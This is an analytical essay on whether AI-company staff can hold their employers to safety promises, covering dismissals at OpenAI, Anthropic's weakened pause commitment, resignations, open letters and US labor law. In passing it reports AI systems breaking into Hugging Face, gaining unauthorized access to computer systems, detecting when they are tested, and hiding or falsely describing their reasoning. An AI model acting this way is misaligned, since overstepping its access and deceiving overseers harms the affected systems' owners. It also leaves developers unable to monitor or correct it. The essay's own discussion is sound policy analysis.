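OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024, it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had worked with the team before moving to research on reasoning. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation, but that it wasn't clear what the two had allegedly leaked.

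Aschenbrenner later said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The blogger thezvi finds it credible that OpenAI used this as a pretext to dismiss him for taking security concerns to the board.

In both cases, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers while investigating a leak. The researchers had been in touch with outsiders but said they had shared nothing sensitive. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him explicitly what he had done wrong, so other people could at least argue about whether it justified dismissal. In the 2026 case, the researchers and OpenAI disagree about what the accusation is.

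OpenAI was already worried about leaks before it dismissed Aschenbrenner. Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information* reports that OpenAI was advertising for an "insider risk investigator" by mid-January 2024. This makes it more plausible that the leak inquiry was genuine, though a company can sincerely investigate leaks and still be quicker to dismiss its critics.

### Why a dismissal can silence other people

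Dismissals can frighten the remaining staff even if the company had good reasons for them. Between them, Korbak, Balesni and Wang had talked to auditors, used Signal, criticized OpenAI in public and argued for limits on new designs. A colleague who doesn't know which of these led to the dismissals may avoid all of them.

Even the possibility that OpenAI retaliated could deter her. Suppose she has $9 million in unvested shares and thinks that reporting a concern would raise her chance of losing her job this year from 1% to 5%. Reporting would then cost her an expected $360,000 in shares alone. She might pay that to expose a clear breach, but probably not to pass on a suspicion that could be wrong. Many breaches first come to light as suspicions, so her silence would make detection less likely.

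In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that it warns everyone still at the company against raising concerns.

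It is hard to measure how much speech the October dismissals have deterred, because people rarely say that they have decided to keep quiet. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns, but he is not a neutral witness. thezvi noticed that people at OpenAI hadn't commented on the case. They may have been afraid or known something that supported OpenAI's account.

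OpenAI replies that it can't do its work "without a high degree of trust", and AI developers do have secrets worth stealing. A few weeks before the dismissals, police arrested a Saudi national for allegedly bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms, according to The Free Press Journal. Secrecy can also help safety. If a new technique makes models both more powerful and harder to monitor, a leak could lead every competitor to copy it. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist warned of an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor.

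The right-to-warn signatories also accepted that companies need to protect trade secrets. But a model's architecture can be both a trade secret and the evidence that a company has broken a promise. A company could reduce this conflict by telling staff in advance which outsiders they may talk to, through which channels and about what. In their letter, Korbak, Balesni and Wang asked OpenAI to do this, and thezvi called it a key early test of whether the company wants its researchers to speak.

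## Did researchers leave when Anthropic weakened its pause commitment?

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, a pledge to stop training or releasing more dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards for them. The company announced the change, made in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, so staff didn't need a leak to learn about it.

Anthropic's weakening of its pause commitment is a strong test of whether researchers can hold a company to its word. Everyone could see the change, so the chance of detection (d) was 100%. Anthropic also recruits people who care about safety. In a reply quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that the policy "definitely played some role" in attracting them, though he thought that talk of not pushing the frontier of AI had mattered more. If the threat of losing staff could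 protect any safety promise, it should have protected this one. Yet Anthropic dropped the pledge, and public accounts mention nobody who resigned in response.

### What changed in the policy

The original September 2023 policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outran its ability to follow the safety procedures. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the October 2024 revision as maintaining the commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

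The pledge already had an exception. In version 2, as quoted by thezvi, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer was passing a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation.

In version 3.0, Anthropic separates what it plans to do alone from its recommendations for the whole industry, and writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay in two situations, but only for "highly capable" models. For now, a model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one.

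| Situation | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lacks adequate safeguards for a more dangerous model | Pause training or delay release | Weigh risks against benefits and explain the decision in a Risk Report |
| A rival goes ahead without equivalent safeguards | May lower its own safeguards, while admitting the risk and campaigning for regulation | No promise to pause |
| Anthropic has a highly capable model and clearly no rival soon will | Pause if safeguards are inadequate | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
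| Every rival with a highly capable model has strong safeguards | Pause if safeguards are inadequate | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |

Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether the last two situations apply. Its staff won't either, so they could rarely prove that the company had broken these promises.

Anthropic promised less in version 3.0 of its policy, but it also gave staff better ways to check whether it keeps its promises. It shares unredacted Risk Reports with its regular-clearance staff, and someone who suspects a violation can report it to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer in charge of the policy.

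### Was it a broken promise?

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, accepts this but still considers the change a breach. In a comment on Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, as Ulysses was bound to the mast when he sailed past the Sirens.

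One of his examples was Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger had once rebuked a critic for saying that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. After version 3.0 came out, he said he had meant only that the text stated clear conditions, and that Anthropic could always have changed them. Habryka replied that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time.

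Holden Karnofsky, who had pushed for the revision inside Anthropic since February 2025, wishes the original policy hadn't given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment. But he was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen of people making important plans because of it. Another commenter had claimed that many people chose their careers partly because of the promise. That is plausible, given what Thomas said about recruitment, but nobody has counted how many did.

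### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic's main reason for weakening the commitment was that a pause by one company might not make the world safer. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

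Anthropic added in its announcement that its test results were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models knew enough biology to pass most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe. But the evidence, including an extensive laboratory trial, didn't show that they were dangerous either. Anthropic also said that governments had done less than it hoped, and that a company acting alone might be unable to build some of the safeguards that later models would need.

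Karnofsky was blunter about what keeping the promise would have required. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years it would have models that needed protection against state-backed hackers under the old policy, as people understood it. He saw no plausible way to protect them in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

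This makes the gain from breaking the promise (G) very large. In the earlier example, a two-month delay cost a company of Anthropic's size $1.35 billion, so a two-year pause would cost 12 times as much, or $16.2 billion. Suppose, as before, that each departure costs the company $15 million and the damage to future hiring costs another $100 million. Even if staff were certain to learn of a broken promise, about 1,070 people would have to be ready to leave for the promise to be credible. That is a fifth of Anthropic's staff in September 2026.

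Anthropic might also have lost staff if it had paused. Karnofsky expected that if the company stopped alone, it would look deluded, and rivals would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit. Some capabilities researchers mainly want to work on the best models and might leave a company that stopped building them. So the fear of losing staff doesn't necessarily give executives a reason to keep a promise to pause.

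In February, though, the promise did not yet require Anthropic to pause. The company wrote that the situation it feared, pausing while less careful rivals pressed ahead, had not yet arisen. It also said it would maintain or improve its existing protections against people using its models to make biological and chemical weapons. Researchers lost an assurance about future models, which is probably easier to accept than seeing the company remove a safeguard from a current one.

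### How staff reacted

The Anthropic employees who commented publicly mostly defended the new policy, some with regret. Sam Bowman, a safety researcher, described it as an attempt to find the firm commitments that would do the most good in a political environment worse than the company had expected. He wrote, "We misjudged what the environment would look like, which is sad."

Thomas felt something like grief for the original policy but thought the new one was better. He also criticized Anthropic and himself, writing that in 2023 and 2024 the company and many of its employees had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they turned out to be, which showed "pretty poor judgement".

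Karnofsky mentions a fair amount of discussion inside the company about whether the new safety roadmap would motivate people as strongly as the threat of a pause had, which suggests that some colleagues had doubts. The public comments don't reliably show how many did, since an employee who strongly disagreed might have preferred to say so privately.

thezvi published a long account of the reaction five weeks after the change, and it mentions no resignation. In September, Nolan wrote that Anthropic had largely avoided the dramatic public resignations that had troubled OpenAI. Somebody may have left quietly over the policy. But a quiet departure puts little pressure on a company, and a large walkout would have been hard to hide.

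One well-known researcher left that month. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, announced on 9 February that he was resigning and hoped to study poetry. The new policy took effect 15 days later. In an open letter, he wrote that the world was in peril from AI, bioweapons and a series of connected crises. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and at Anthropic, how hard it was to let values govern actions, and that people at the company faced constant pressure to set aside what mattered most.

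Sharma's letter didn't accuse Anthropic of breaking a particular promise or mention the scaling policy. Staff could already read drafts of the policy's new version, so the dates don't rule out a connection, but the letter is too general to count as a protest against it.

### Why there was no walkout

Many researchers may have agreed with Anthropic's reasons. Even Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, although he wanted people to hold the company accountable for having made the promise. A researcher who thinks a promise was a mistake suffers little moral loss (M) when her employer drops it. She may have doubted it all along, as Thomas did. He said he had been fairly open about thinking a unilateral pause was unlikely.

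Researchers may also have stayed because of their shares. Anthropic's value was rising quickly, and anyone who left would have forfeited unvested equity. Money can also influence what people believe. A commenter on Karnofsky's post complained that critics were ignoring obvious conflicts of interest, since Karnofsky is married to one of Anthropic's co-founders. Equity could easily explain why someone who disliked the change stayed and said nothing. It explains less about people like Thomas, who publicly defended the new policy while admitting that he and his colleagues had misled people about the old one.

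Researchers may also have thought every other employer was worse. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he could go to Anthropic. In February 2026, a disappointed Anthropic researcher who wanted to keep working on frontier models had no obviously safer company to join. She could have left the industry, but many people at Anthropic believe the world is safer with them in the race. Someone who believes this will probably stay even if she is very unhappy about the policy.

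Anthropic also gave its staff plenty of warning. According to Thomas, employees could follow discussion of something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025, and drafts close to the final version had been widely visible for at least three months. Staff could object while the policy could still change. The slow process also meant that the change did not come as a sudden betrayal, and anyone who joined in 2025 could soon find out that the pledge might not last.

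Agreement is probably the most important of these explanations, at least among the people who spoke, and it is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that staff can enforce safety promises. Besley and Ghatak's model predicts that a mission-driven employer will hire people who share its mission. Many of the people at Anthropic also seem to share the company's theory that it should pursue that mission by staying at the frontier, because others would be less careful. If executives conclude that this theory requires them to drop a promise, many of their researchers will agree.

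### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The most prominent resignation from Anthropic came seven months later. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving, and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*.

Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Companies should worry most about losing people like him, capabilities researchers who care about safety. But he had been at Anthropic for only four months, so his departure probably hurt the company more through publicity than through lost knowledge.

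He also gave up all his Anthropic equity. He told Mills that employees had to stay for six months before any of it vested, and he left two months before that. If his shares vested evenly over four years, waiting would have secured him an eighth of his grant, around the time Anthropic listed on the stock market. His decision not to wait is good evidence that he meant what he said. Giving up the equity also made him more believable because, as he pointed out, he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

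Leaving didn't cost Coxon everything, because he still had equity in OpenAI, which gave him a financial interest in a competitor of the company he was criticizing. But he criticized OpenAI too, writing that its staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", so he probably wasn't trying to raise its share price.

He didn't leave over a broken promise. He told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was concerned about what would happen next. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said, or skip steps in overseeing the models. He also worried that models were becoming harder to monitor and now routinely detected when someone was testing them.

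He did say that neither company was "acting responsibly", but he probably meant that racing to build superintelligence is irresponsible even if a company follows all its own rules. Only a safety framework that stopped the race would satisfy someone who believes that.

The timing also makes it unlikely that he felt betrayed by version 3.0. He joined Anthropic around May 2026, about three months after the company dropped the pause commitment, so he took the job under the weaker policy. He seems to have reached his decision gradually. In an interview reported by The Irish Times, he said that incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face had increased his concern, and that "eventually it kind of snapped".

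In the earlier model's terms, Coxon's M was high even though, as far as he knew, Anthropic had kept its word. To deter a resignation like his, a company would have to change its whole strategy, because keeping its existing promises wouldn't be enough.

### The colleagues who agreed and stayed

Two senior researchers at Anthropic publicly supported much of what Coxon had said and kept their jobs. Nolan quotes Hubinger as writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, and said Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one.

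Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote, speaking for himself and not the company, that AI developers keep developing AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He said researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" and no reliable way to align the systems they are building.

Other colleagues said similar things in private. "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat quoted in a New York Times report, which The Irish Times republished. Another wrote that Coxon had taken the group chat public, and that this was good.

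These reactions make it less likely that staff accepted the February change because they were relaxed about the danger. Many seem to have been frightened already. A person who thinks AI might kill everyone can still think it would be pointless for Anthropic to pause alone, and believe instead that all the companies should slow down together. More than 1,300 employees of frontier developers had signed a letter that July calling for tools to slow the automation of AI development.

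In Hirschman's terms, Hubinger and Marks used voice rather than exit. Their warnings carried more weight because they still led safety teams at the company. But by staying, they also showed executives that even researchers who see a serious risk of human extinction may not leave. An executive who had feared a mass resignation over safety might reasonably have worried less about one afterwards.

### Two departures from OpenAI

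Zoë Hitzig and David Robinson, who left OpenAI the same year, also complained about the company's direction more than about a specific broken promise. Hitzig, a researcher there for two years, resigned in February, the week OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She wrote in a New York Times essay that she didn't consider advertising immoral and expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's stated principles. But she feared that the revenue would give the company strong reasons to override its own rules later.

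Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted AI developers to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup stop a single human mistake from causing a disaster. He thought OpenAI had thrived by trial and error but should no longer work that way. He wrote that the company was hurrying through its releases and "failing to achieve the level of care" he considered necessary.

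Robinson's complaint focused more on past events than Coxon's or Hitzig's did. He pointed to OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage.

Researchers who leave because they expect bad behavior can warn the public early, but they can't resign later if the company breaks a promise.

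### Did staff pressure produce the evaluator commitments?

On 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress on AI capabilities. He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company and examine its models and safeguards. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

The timing suggests that staff had some influence. The Irish Times reports that after Coxon resigned, workers at AI companies urged their top executives to pause development until proper safeguards were in place. That week, Altman told an OpenAI staff meeting that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. He presumably raised the subject there because he thought employees cared about it.

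But executives had other reasons to act. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic soon disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) notes that both companies had paused some evaluations in response, and that Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". So the company had begun to change course before Coxon left. Members of Congress were also calling for investigations, and both companies were preparing to go public.

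The security incidents caused much of the staff concern, so the two are hard to separate. Nolan writes that both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated, partly because of growing worry within the industry. Anthropic paused some of its training about six months after dropping its promise to pause. It seems to have paused because something had gone visibly wrong, which is a stronger reason than an old promise about models that might be dangerous.

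The commitment to evaluators also resembles an earlier Anthropic plan. In the February policy, Anthropic said it would work toward outside review of its Risk Reports, and it was already running pilots. Embedded evaluators go further, but Amodei could have been considering them for months. Four days is also a short time to prepare a long essay with a new company commitment.

The researchers had asked for a pause, but the new step that Anthropic promised to take by itself was to let more outsiders in. If staff pressure was the main cause, executives responded with a much smaller concession than a pause. Early drafts of the essay would help show whether it was. If Amodei had written about embedded evaluators before 8 September, Coxon's resignation at most made him publish sooner. Messages in which executives discussed who else might resign would be evidence that staff pressure was the main cause.

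Both companies have started to carry out the commitments, Anthropic through its October deal with METR and OpenAI through its November agreements with four organizations. Neither seems to have given outsiders quite the same access as employees. None of these agreements restores the pause commitment. An embedded evaluator may be able to tell the public that a model lacks adequate safeguards, but Anthropic can still release it.

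## Have employees who stayed changed their companies' decisions?

Most of the researchers who agreed with Jacob Coxon's September 2026 warning kept their jobs and argued from inside, which Hirschman called voice. Technology workers have sometimes changed a company's decision by doing this. They have had the most success when the company had little to lose by agreeing, and the changes they won haven't always lasted.

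### Google and Project Maven

In 2018, Google had a contract with the US Department of Defense for Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees, roughly 5% of the staff, signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". About a dozen people resigned.

That June, Google said it wouldn't renew the contract. It then published principles in which it promised not to design AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. The employees didn't get everything they wanted, because Google also said it would keep working with the military in other areas. But staff pressure very probably caused the change. Managers had defended the contract until employees objected, and most of the pressure came from inside the company, though some academics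 protested too.

Google's Maven contract was reportedly worth about $9 million, and the company's yearly revenue was more than $100 billion. Some managers had hoped the contract would lead to much larger ones. Dropping it didn't delay any of Google's main products, and the military still got its system because other contractors continued the work.

Google removed the promise about weapons and surveillance from its principles in February 2025, less than seven years after making it, citing global competition over AI. Many signers of the 2018 letter had presumably left by then. Employees who win a promise have to be willing to fight for it again when the company wants to rewrite it, and by then they may no longer work there.

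### Military use in 2026

In February 2026, the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to lift its bans on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that kill without human oversight. Anthropic refused. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI then signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their own executives to refuse the same demands. They argued that the Pentagon was pressuring each company with the fear that another would give in.

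OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon within days and said it contained similar limits. The company soon revised the agreement to rule out domestic surveillance more clearly. The letter may have contributed to the revision, but users were also criticizing OpenAI, and Altman had said before the deal that he shared Anthropic's limits. So the case that staff influenced the company is much weaker here than for Maven.

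In 2025, the Financial Times reported that about 300 people at Google DeepMind in London were trying to join a union, partly because Google had dropped its promise about weapons. UK staff have since voted to unionize. Under British law, a union that wins formal recognition can make an employer bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but not over which armies the company sells to, though Google could agree to discuss that. So the vote is better evidence that AI researchers will organize than that they can change a contract.

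### OpenAI's president and the super PAC

OpenAI employees had a clearer success in the summer of 2026, over political donations. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political group that can spend unlimited sums on American elections. It backs candidates who favor the AI industry. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave it $25 million in 2025, and the group said they would give another $25 million in 2026.

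Brockman said he was donating in a personal capacity. But OpenAI employees criticized the donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block AI regulation, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), which draws on New York Times and Wall Street Journal reports. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports one employee's description of a tense meeting in May, at which staff pressed the head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, to clarify OpenAI's relationship with the group. The article doesn't say how many attended.

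Drawing on internal Slack messages, Lovely (2026) reports in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave employees an advance look at a blog post on 1 June. In it, OpenAI wrote that no outside political group spoke for the company. Ten days later, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told staff on Slack that he felt terrible that the super PAC he and his wife had donated to had "become so much of a distraction for people here". He added that they had "no plans to donate more at this time".

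This is fairly good evidence that employees changed his mind. He linked the subject to its effect on staff, and he told them privately instead of announcing it to improve his public image. But the super PAC had expected the money in the first quarter, so he had missed that date before the May meeting. Employees may have complained earlier, or he may have had his own doubts. In an interview that May, he said he disagreed with some of the group's spending. Stan also reports that a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance, credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI. It had an interest in saying so, since a group of OpenAI employees had said they would pool more than $200,000 for it.

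The employees won a limited victory. Leading the Future also had $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, so it could manage without the Brockmans' second donation. OpenAI's post pleased some staff, and one researcher said they could now show it to people who worked in Congress. But Transformer found that the post didn't mention that Lehane had advised on the group's creation. The director of an affiliated organization had also named OpenAI as one of his funders, though OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny the claim.

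OpenAI gave up almost nothing by agreeing to what staff wanted, because the money was Brockman's and the company continued to oppose any regulation it had opposed before. In the earlier model, the gain from ignoring staff (G) was close to zero, so even a small risk of losing some of them was enough reason to listen.

Employees can object only to decisions they hear about. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin says that Anthropic circulated its draft federal bill in a way that made it very hard for insiders to object. Amodei later conceded that the company could have handled this better. Anthropic promised to rewrite the bill, probably mostly because outsiders criticized it fiercely online. Wiblin urged employees to keep pressing the company, because the changes it had described still wouldn't let a state halt the training of a dangerous model.

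### Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier*, the largest collective statement by AI developers' staff, appeared on 28 July 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It also said that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone.

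They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", such as ways for one country to check that another had slowed down. They didn't ask for a slowdown yet, and they didn't ask their employers to do anything or threaten to quit.

The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir saved that day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Almost a quarter withheld their names, which is striking because the request was mild and several of their companies' most senior executives had signed publicly.

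Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, later put the total at 1,386. In a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, she guessed that this was about 8% to 10% of all frontier AI developers' employees. That would be right if the companies together employed about 14,000 to 17,000 people. Andrew Trask got a lower figure on the evening of the launch by comparing the names with employee numbers on LinkedIn, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

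| Company | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

Wang may have been counting only technical staff. But the signatories also included a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer, so dividing the number of signatories by the number of researchers would exaggerate support among researchers.

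Who signed matters more than what percentage signed when judging whether staff have power. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, Meta's chief scientist, and people who work on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. These are capabilities researchers, whose loss would probably hurt a company most. Concern about the pace of AI clearly extends well beyond the safety teams. One OpenAI employee wrote that he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training and now "kind of" wished it were harder.

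We can't tell from the signatures how many of these people would resign. thezvi praised the letter's careful wording because people could sign it without believing that a slowdown was needed now or accepting any particular view of the danger. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, complained that this made the letter too soft. He thought the phrase about realizing AI's potential made a grave threat sound like a good thing that needed a little extra care. A stronger letter would have had fewer signatures, but executives would have learned more from each one.

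Dario Amodei signed the letter, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, so it is also misleading to describe it as employees putting pressure on their bosses. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had already discussed the need to pace development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Staff may have helped persuade executives that the subject mattered, but the endorsements look more like agreement than a concession.

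Executives had good reason to like the request. If the government's tools made rivals slow down too, each company would lose much less by keeping a promise to pause, and fewer researchers would have to threaten to leave to make the promise credible.

The signatories have so far had little success with the government they addressed. Wright (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* that President Trump dismissed the later calls for a slowdown as a "HOAX" that would help China.

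### The disputes over unreleased models

By November 2026, some OpenAI and Anthropic employees wanted their companies to stop releasing new frontier models, and others wanted them to stop training new ones. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release.

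The models had become difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning from researchers or gave a false account of it. Some of the sources thought these problems had technical solutions, while others did not.

Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and researchers feared that executives would choose profit over safety. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back "even when it costs us". It said it had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow for more security.

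Anthropic has a point about internal models. A company that withholds a model from the public loses sales but can still use it for AI research, which many of these employees consider the most dangerous use. Fewer outsiders, and perhaps fewer employees, would know what the model could do. A ban on releases could therefore satisfy some staff while making a broken promise harder to detect.

The delay to pretraining is a more substantial concession, if staff caused it, but Anthropic's own security incidents may also have contributed. If employees asked for the delay in writing and executives had planned to start training sooner, the company's records would show both. Some of the sources worked outside the companies, so the number of sources is not the number of employees who protested.

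Amodei made a broader promise after Anthropic's shares began trading that month. He wrote that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident that its models were safe and would remain under human control. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he added, in a statement quoted by Wright. The promise gives employees something to hold him to, but he and his colleagues will decide how much confidence is enough.

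### Should a worried researcher quit or stay?

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that even a few concerned people can do a lot of good inside a careless company. He imagines a rushed developer that doesn't take seriously the risk of its own AI working against it, though about ten of its employees do. They have little influence, but they can monitor how the company uses its models internally, add other safeguards that are easy to adopt, and collect evidence of danger that might persuade people elsewhere. They keep their jobs by making it easier for the company to let them work than to fire them.

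Critics doubt that ten people could do even this. Almost every useful safeguard makes somebody's work harder, if only because safety staff must keep asking busy colleagues for information. A careless company might refuse to let the ten publish alarming results. Supporters concede that some of the ten would need unusual drive and political skill, which most safety researchers don't have.

If Shlegeris is right, a researcher should usually stay at a company with very few safety staff, but one researcher makes less difference at Anthropic, which has many. His argument gives little support to the idea that staff can enforce safety promises, though, because the ten employees he describes succeed by asking only for things that require almost no sacrifice from the company. They couldn't make it delay a valuable model, and the promises that most need enforcing are the ones that require large sacrifices.

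The same facts can also be used to argue for leaving. If the people who stay can win only safeguards that demand little of the company, their work may speed up the race more than their objections slow it. By staying, they may also make a reckless company look responsible. A researcher who leaves stops contributing, and if she explains why she left, she may alert the public, as Coxon did.

Someone with $9 million in unvested shares will find it easy to believe that she does more good by staying, and she may be right. She could guard against wishful thinking by writing down in advance what the company would have to do to make her leave, and showing the list to a friend who owns no shares.

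Employees who are thinking of leaving can also threaten to quit unless the company meets a demand, which gives managers a chance to respond before they lose anyone. The blogger Scott Alexander's contacts recommend that these employees talk to Psst, a nonprofit that gives tech workers legal advice and may suggest making such a threat.

Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that employees should organize. They could jointly demand to know how much computing power goes to safety, set a deadline for giving outside evaluators the access that executives promised, or object when the company dismisses someone on doubtful grounds. If the company refused, they could strike.

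Striking would cost a researcher far less than resigning. Two unpaid weeks on a $500,000 salary would cost her about $19,000, while leaving could cost her $9 million in unvested shares. Many people who would never resign over a broken promise might therefore be willing to strike over it. The main risk is losing her job. If she thought there was a 5% chance of that, her expected loss in shares would be $450,000.

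But if keeping a safety promise would delay a model by two months, the company would lose less time by enduring a two-week strike. Staff would have to convince executives that they could hold up the model for longer than two months, or that many employees would leave afterwards.

The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff is trying to organize employees, but it has had only a few months to get results. It started as an informal side project, and Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it two days after Coxon resigned. According to The Irish Times, its stated aims are to create "stronger safeguards" and help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin encouraged people who stayed in their jobs to ask how to use their leverage. Alexander says the coalition supports interested employees and is looking into ways to organize.

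### What US labor law protects

Alexander is right that employees don't need a recognized union to get some legal protection. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector employees who act together "for the purpose of collective bargaining or other mutual aid or protection". A group of two can be enough to qualify. In 1962, the Supreme Court ruled in favor of seven nonunion workers whose employer had fired them for walking out of a freezing machine shop.

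The law protects workers who protest over their interests as employees, so the subject of the protest matters. The Supreme Court held in 1978 that this protection could cover political leaflets about the minimum wage, but it said that some causes would be too remote from employees' interests. AI researchers could probably bargain over whistleblower protection or an understaffed safety team. They would have more difficulty bargaining over a military contract or the release of a dangerous model.

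Alexander suggests starting with recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, because it would also automate researchers' jobs. This is clever because job losses are an ordinary labor issue, but employees would have to make the connection themselves. *Pacing the Frontier* discusses control and oversight and doesn't mention its signatories' jobs.

The Act also excludes supervisors, including people who use independent judgment to direct other employees' work, and the courts exclude managers who make company policy. Many of the most valuable researchers at AI companies lead teams, so the Act may not protect them.

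Legal protection also depends on the form of the protest. Alexander imagines employees jointly refusing to build a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor. The law generally doesn't protect workers who refuse one part of their job while still being paid for the rest, so these employees would be safer stopping work altogether. Public criticism carries a similar risk. In 1953, the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who, during a labor dispute, handed out leaflets attacking their station's programs without mentioning the dispute.

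The table gives the likely answers for employees who are not supervisors or managers. Whistleblower laws might protect some of them when this Act doesn't, and California separately limits employers' control over their staff's political activity.

| What a group of employees does | Does the labor act protect them? |
|---|---|
| Asks for protection for colleagues who report risks | Yes |
| Strikes over plans to automate their jobs | Probably |
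| Strikes over the release of a dangerous model | Probably not, unless they tie it to their own working conditions |
| Refuses to work on one project but continues with others | Probably not |
| Tells the public that the company's product is dangerous, without mentioning a labor dispute | Probably not |

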